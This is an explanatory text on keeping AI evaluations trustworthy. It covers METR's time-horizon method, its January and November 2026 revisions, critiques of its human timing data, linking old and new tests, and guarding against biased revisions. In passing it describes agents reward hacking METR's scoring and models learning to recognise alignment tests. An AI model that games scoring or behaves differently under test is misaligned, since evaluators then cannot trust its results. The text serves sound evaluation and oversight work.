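| Saturation | Whether the top scores are within about two standard errors of the highest score the answer key allows | The person responsible for the test | The scores, and the claims that the test no longer supports |
| Errors in questions or answer key | Whether rescoring changes a published result or a past decision | Doctors who don't know which models passed which questions | Each error, and all scores before and after the fix |
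| Changed use | Whether the test still resembles the setting | The board, because it sets the purpose | The new use, and any differences that nobody has tested |
| Better elicitation | Whether older models also improve with the new method | Evaluators who don't work for the developer | Both set-ups and both sets of scores |
| A failure the test did not predict | Whether the test has questions of that kind | A reviewer who did not write the test | The failure, and the questions added in response |
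| A set date | All of the above, and whether anyone still uses the result | The board | The decision, even if nothing changes |

A short calculation can show whether the test is saturated. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 98%. A model that passes 190 of the 200 questions scores 95%, with a standard error of 1.5 points, so its score is barely distinguishable from a perfect model's. The service should then stop using the test to choose between top models, but could still use it as a quick check that an update hasn't made the model worse.

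A single bad outcome doesn't always mean that the test needs changing. The test already predicted that the model would mishandle half of all emergencies, so one missed heart attack is no surprise. The 30 failures in which a patient left out an important symptom are a stronger reason to change it, because none of its questions covered that situation.

Tests of behaviour can also go out of date even if their questions stay the same, because the results become less trustworthy as models get better at recognising the tests. METR's *Notes* summarise a November 2026 study in which AI agents investigated 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the alignment tests looked fake.

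The set review date is meant to catch problems that nobody has a reason to report. For example, a test that is too easy on every model gives good results, and people rarely ask for a review when results are good.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon has gone through most of these triggers in under two years, and METR has published enough of its data for outsiders to check the effects. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method:

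1. METR pays skilled people to do each task, typically about four per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For times of 1 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours.) For 29% of the 228 tasks in the version from early 2026, it had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the result. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.
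3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has two unknowns, the horizon h and a slope β. For a task that takes a person time t:

log-odds of success = β × ln(h/t)

When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). Suppose two agents both have a 50% horizon of two hours. If the first has a slope of 1, its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or 30 minutes. If the second has a slope of 0.5, its 80% horizon is a sixteenth, or 7.5 minutes. The first is far more useful to anyone who needs an agent to succeed most of the time.

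Fitting both horizons with one simple curve can make an agent that improves only at long tasks appear to get worse at short ones, as METR (2026) acknowledges. For example, if the improvement raises the first agent's 50% horizon to three hours but flattens its slope to 0.7, its 80% horizon falls from 30 minutes to 25.

A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an agent can work alone for two hours, or do whatever an employee does in that time. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times are new to the tasks. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer, and expects someone who already knew the project to be quicker.

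### The January 2026 revision

By late 2025 the best models could do most of the tasks, so the time horizon measure was close to saturation. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the revision that followed, in which METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, taking the total from 170 to 228. METR removed or updated tasks mostly because they were confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

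| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (95% interval 110 to 1,268) | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

Adding more long tasks made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 much more precise. But it also lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, so measured progress over the same period became faster. Horizons grew about 4.6-fold a year at the old doubling time and about 6.9-fold at the new one.

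The new doubling time is inside the old 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval shows how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set came from the old one. METR thinks the added tasks probably follow a slightly different pattern of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The revision therefore slightly changed what the time horizon measures.

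METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own system, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with Vivaria. It then ran three models on the new tasks with both systems, and the horizons differed by no more than three minutes. Most of the change in the published estimates therefore came from the tasks and from random variation. Without a comparison like this, an evaluator who changes the questions and the software together can't tell which affected the score.

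Two more changes followed within months. In March, METR corrected its curve fitting, which had mistakenly included a penalty term. According to METR (2026), the correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The notice partly retired the measure, because METR kept the test but withdrew the claims it could no longer support.

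### The November 2026 update

METR's next revision added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. At the 131-day doubling time from the January version, a model with a four-hour horizon would reach 16 hours in less than nine months, so a yearly review would come too late for a test that becomes unreliable at 16 hours.

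METR increasingly relies on expert judgement to rate the difficulty of its longest tasks. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January version and used estimates for the other 26. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. Timing several skilled people on a task that lasts for weeks would be slow and expensive, so estimates are hard to avoid. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial could tell long tasks from short ones, but people with that skill can still make estimates that are consistently too high or too low. The update includes a section on robustness checks and an appendix on estimating difficulty, and both deserve as much attention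 as the headline results.

METR also added open-ended tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers rated the designs. They judged none of them useful. They still placed recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the bar is evidently lower than usefulness. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

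These results show that models are improving unevenly across tasks, which the time horizon alone could obscure. They are also harder to track over time, because a grader's idea of a good design may shift as models improve. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. One remedy would be to mix some of last year's designs with this year's, without labels, and check whether the older ones still get the same ratings.

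### If the human times are wrong

Nine days after the update, a blogger tested how much the results depend on the human times. METR treats each time as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results:

| Result | Effect |
|---|---|
| Doubling time | Moves by less than 10% in every variation |
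| Confidence intervals for horizons | 14% wider |
| Horizons, if the analysis counts failed human attempts | 28% to 47% longer |
| Horizons, if all human times are off by as much as people typically differ | Longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3 |

Leaving out failed attempts makes the estimated time for a task too low, because people who give up would have needed longer than those who succeed. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 8 hours, and two others give up after 10. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is 4 hours. Counting each failure as 10 hours raises the mean to 6.3 hours, which is still too low because the two who gave up would have needed more than 10.

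An error that scales all the human times by the same factor changes the horizons but not the doubling time. If successive models have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and every human time should be 2.3 times as long, the corrected horizons are 2.3, 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4 hours, each still double the one before. A reader can therefore put much more trust in the pace of progress than in any single horizon. If the error could be up to 2.3 times in either direction, a reported horizon of 10 hours could be anything from about 4 to 23, which matters a great deal if a safeguard depends on a fixed number of hours.

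Errors that grow with task length can distort the doubling time. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would finish sooner than a typical professional. Suppose a model's horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings at four months each. If a typical professional would need 32 hours for the tasks recorded as taking 16, the model has made five doublings, one every 3.2 months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned tasks this way and asked METR for the data.

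Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, instead questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they let the data from 26 models determine the relationship, they found that difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. A model can therefore progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results left out of the fitting better than the standard method did.

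Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But if part of the scale is easy for models to cross, some of the rapid growth there may have come from the choice of tasks. They recommend publishing a plot of human time against estimated AI difficulty alongside the horizons, so readers can see where the scale is uneven. METR could do this with little effort, and the plot would become more useful with each batch of longer tasks.

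Other critics object mainly to how people use the time horizon. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the extrapolations from a separate capability index, so they are not METR's measurements. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees give to AI may be impossible.

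Even so, a gap this large is a good reason for a review under the "changed use" trigger. METR designed the horizon to compare models on well-specified tasks, mostly in software, but forecasters now use it to predict when AI will do months of ordinary office work. Recalculating the horizons wouldn't fix this mismatch. Forecasters need to use a separate measure based on real work or make a much weaker claim.

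### Linking an old test to a new one

Revising a test breaks the comparison with earlier results. The simplest way to restore it is to run the old models on the new test, but METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models this way, partly because others were no longer available or would have needed major changes to the software around them. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it kept the old estimates and joined them to the new series.

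If an old model has gone, evaluators can link the tests through questions that appear in both. Item response theory, the family of methods that includes NIST's simple GLMM, treats the log-odds of a pass as the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Suppose model A scored 80% on the health service's original 200 questions. The service then keeps 50 of the harder ones, of which model A passed 30, and adds 150 new questions. Model B takes this second version:

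| | 50 shared questions | 150 new questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | Not tested | 80% (first version) |
| Model B | 80% | 50% | 57.5% (second version) |

Comparing 80% with 57.5% suggests that model B is worse. The link shows the opposite:

1. On the shared questions, model A's log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and model B's are ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Model B's ability is therefore 0.98 higher.
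2. Model B passes half of the new questions, so its log-odds there are 0.
3. Model A's log-odds on the new questions should be 0 − 0.98, which is a 27% chance of passing.
4. Model A would therefore score about 35% on the whole second version, well below model B's 57.5%.

Fifty shared questions are too few for a precise link. The 0.98 has a standard error of about 0.46, so model A's true pass rate on the new questions could be anywhere from about 13% to 48%. Halving that standard error would take about 200 shared questions. If model A were still available, running it once on the 150 new questions would measure its pass rate with a margin of error of only about 7 percentage points either way.

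The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- **One ability explains the results on both tests.** If the new questions mostly test tact and the shared ones test diagnosis, model B's lead in diagnosis says little about how model A would do.
- **The shared questions are as hard as before.** If five of them leaked into model B's training data and account for five of its passes, its real pass rate is 70%, and more than half of its apparent lead disappears.
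- **Everything else is the same.** A more lenient grader or better elicitation the second time would look like greater ability.
- **The choice of shared questions doesn't depend on the results.** If the service keeps questions because model A failed them, it will have failed some by bad luck, and almost any later model will look better by comparison.

### Capability indices

The same method can link whole benchmarks that have no questions in common, provided that some models have been tested on more than one. If models that score 85% on an old benchmark score only 40% on a new one, the new one is about 2.1 units harder on the log-odds scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks this way. Anthropic consulted an internal version of this index in its judgement about Mythos Preview.

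An index can continue for years as individual benchmarks are replaced, because each new benchmark only needs to overlap with earlier ones. But the index's points have no natural meaning. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the time horizon is easier to interpret because it ties ability to human working time, whereas the Epoch index gives up that link to include many kinds of test.

The lack of a natural unit is a serious problem for claims about acceleration. Suppose a developer's best model scores 100, 110 and 130 in successive years. The second gain is twice the first, so the pace of progress seems to have doubled. But if the scale is stretched at the top and the last score should be 120, there was no acceleration. The benchmark scores alone can't show whether progress accelerated, because the answer depends partly on the shape of the curve the analyst chose.

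One safeguard is to look for the same pattern in several measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four capability metrics and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Agreement between metrics is more convincing than a result from one, although metrics built from the same models and similar benchmarks are not fully independent.

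### Changing a measure after an unwelcome result

Revising a test often keeps it relevant but makes it hard to tell whether scores changed because of the models or the questions. Leaving it unchanged keeps scores comparable over time, but only until models score near the maximum or the questions leak. The health service could keep a private core of questions for several years, replace the rest annually, and report the two scores separately.

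People can also improve a result without improving the model by choosing when to revise. Suppose the service has promised not to launch its app unless the model scores 85%, and the model passes 164 of 200 questions, or 82%. The team re-examines the 36 failures, finds 8 faulty questions and removes them. The score becomes 164 out of 192, or 85.4%, and the app can launch. If the team had examined all 200 questions, it might also have found 16 among the passes that were so vague that almost any answer passed. Removing all 24 gives 148 out of 176, or 84.1%, which is too low to launch.

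Honest people can cause the same bias by searching harder for mistakes when a score is disappointing. Suppose ten benchmarks each have a bug that shifts the score by 4 points, five upward and five downward, so the errors cancel out in the average. If the developer finds and fixes only the five bugs that lower its scores, its average will be 2 points too high, even though each correction was justified.

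The system card mentions a context-length bug in Anthropic's testing of Mythos Preview. Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a limit set too low can make a model fail long tasks it could otherwise do. Bugs of this type need particular care. The developer should fix the bug, but it should also check whether the bug affected the older or rival models in the comparison, rerun all of those it affected, and publish the scores from before and after.

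Four practices make it harder to misuse a revision, and the health service could adopt all of them:

- **Advance commitment.** The service writes down its triggers, its rule for removing questions and its launch score before it tests a model. NIST also suggests recording the metrics that an organisation considered but did not use, which would help to expose a late switch to a more flattering one.
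- **An overlap period.** For at least one round, every model takes both the old and the new version, and any decision already in progress uses the old one.
- **A change log.** Each entry gives the date, the reason, the person who asked for the change, whether that person had seen the results, and the effect on every score. METR's page has a dated list that includes the March correction and the May warning, and its public data cover both the old and the revised versions of the horizon.
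- **Reruns.** The service applies each correction to all the models that it still compares. It should also store every answer, so that a new grader can mark old answers after the model itself has gone.

Evaluators can stick too rigidly to a method they committed to in advance. If doctors discover that an answer in the key is dangerous, the service should not keep it for the sake of consistency. It can correct the key immediately, report the scores from the old and new keys, and ask someone with no stake in the launch to decide which score counts.

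A corrected score also has to reach the people who relied on the old one. METR's March correction could have lowered a reported horizon from 10 hours to 8, and someone who had already copied the chart into a policy paper would not have seen the new entry in the list. The health service should therefore record which decisions used each result. If a correction moves a score across the threshold a decision depended on, the board should make that decision again.
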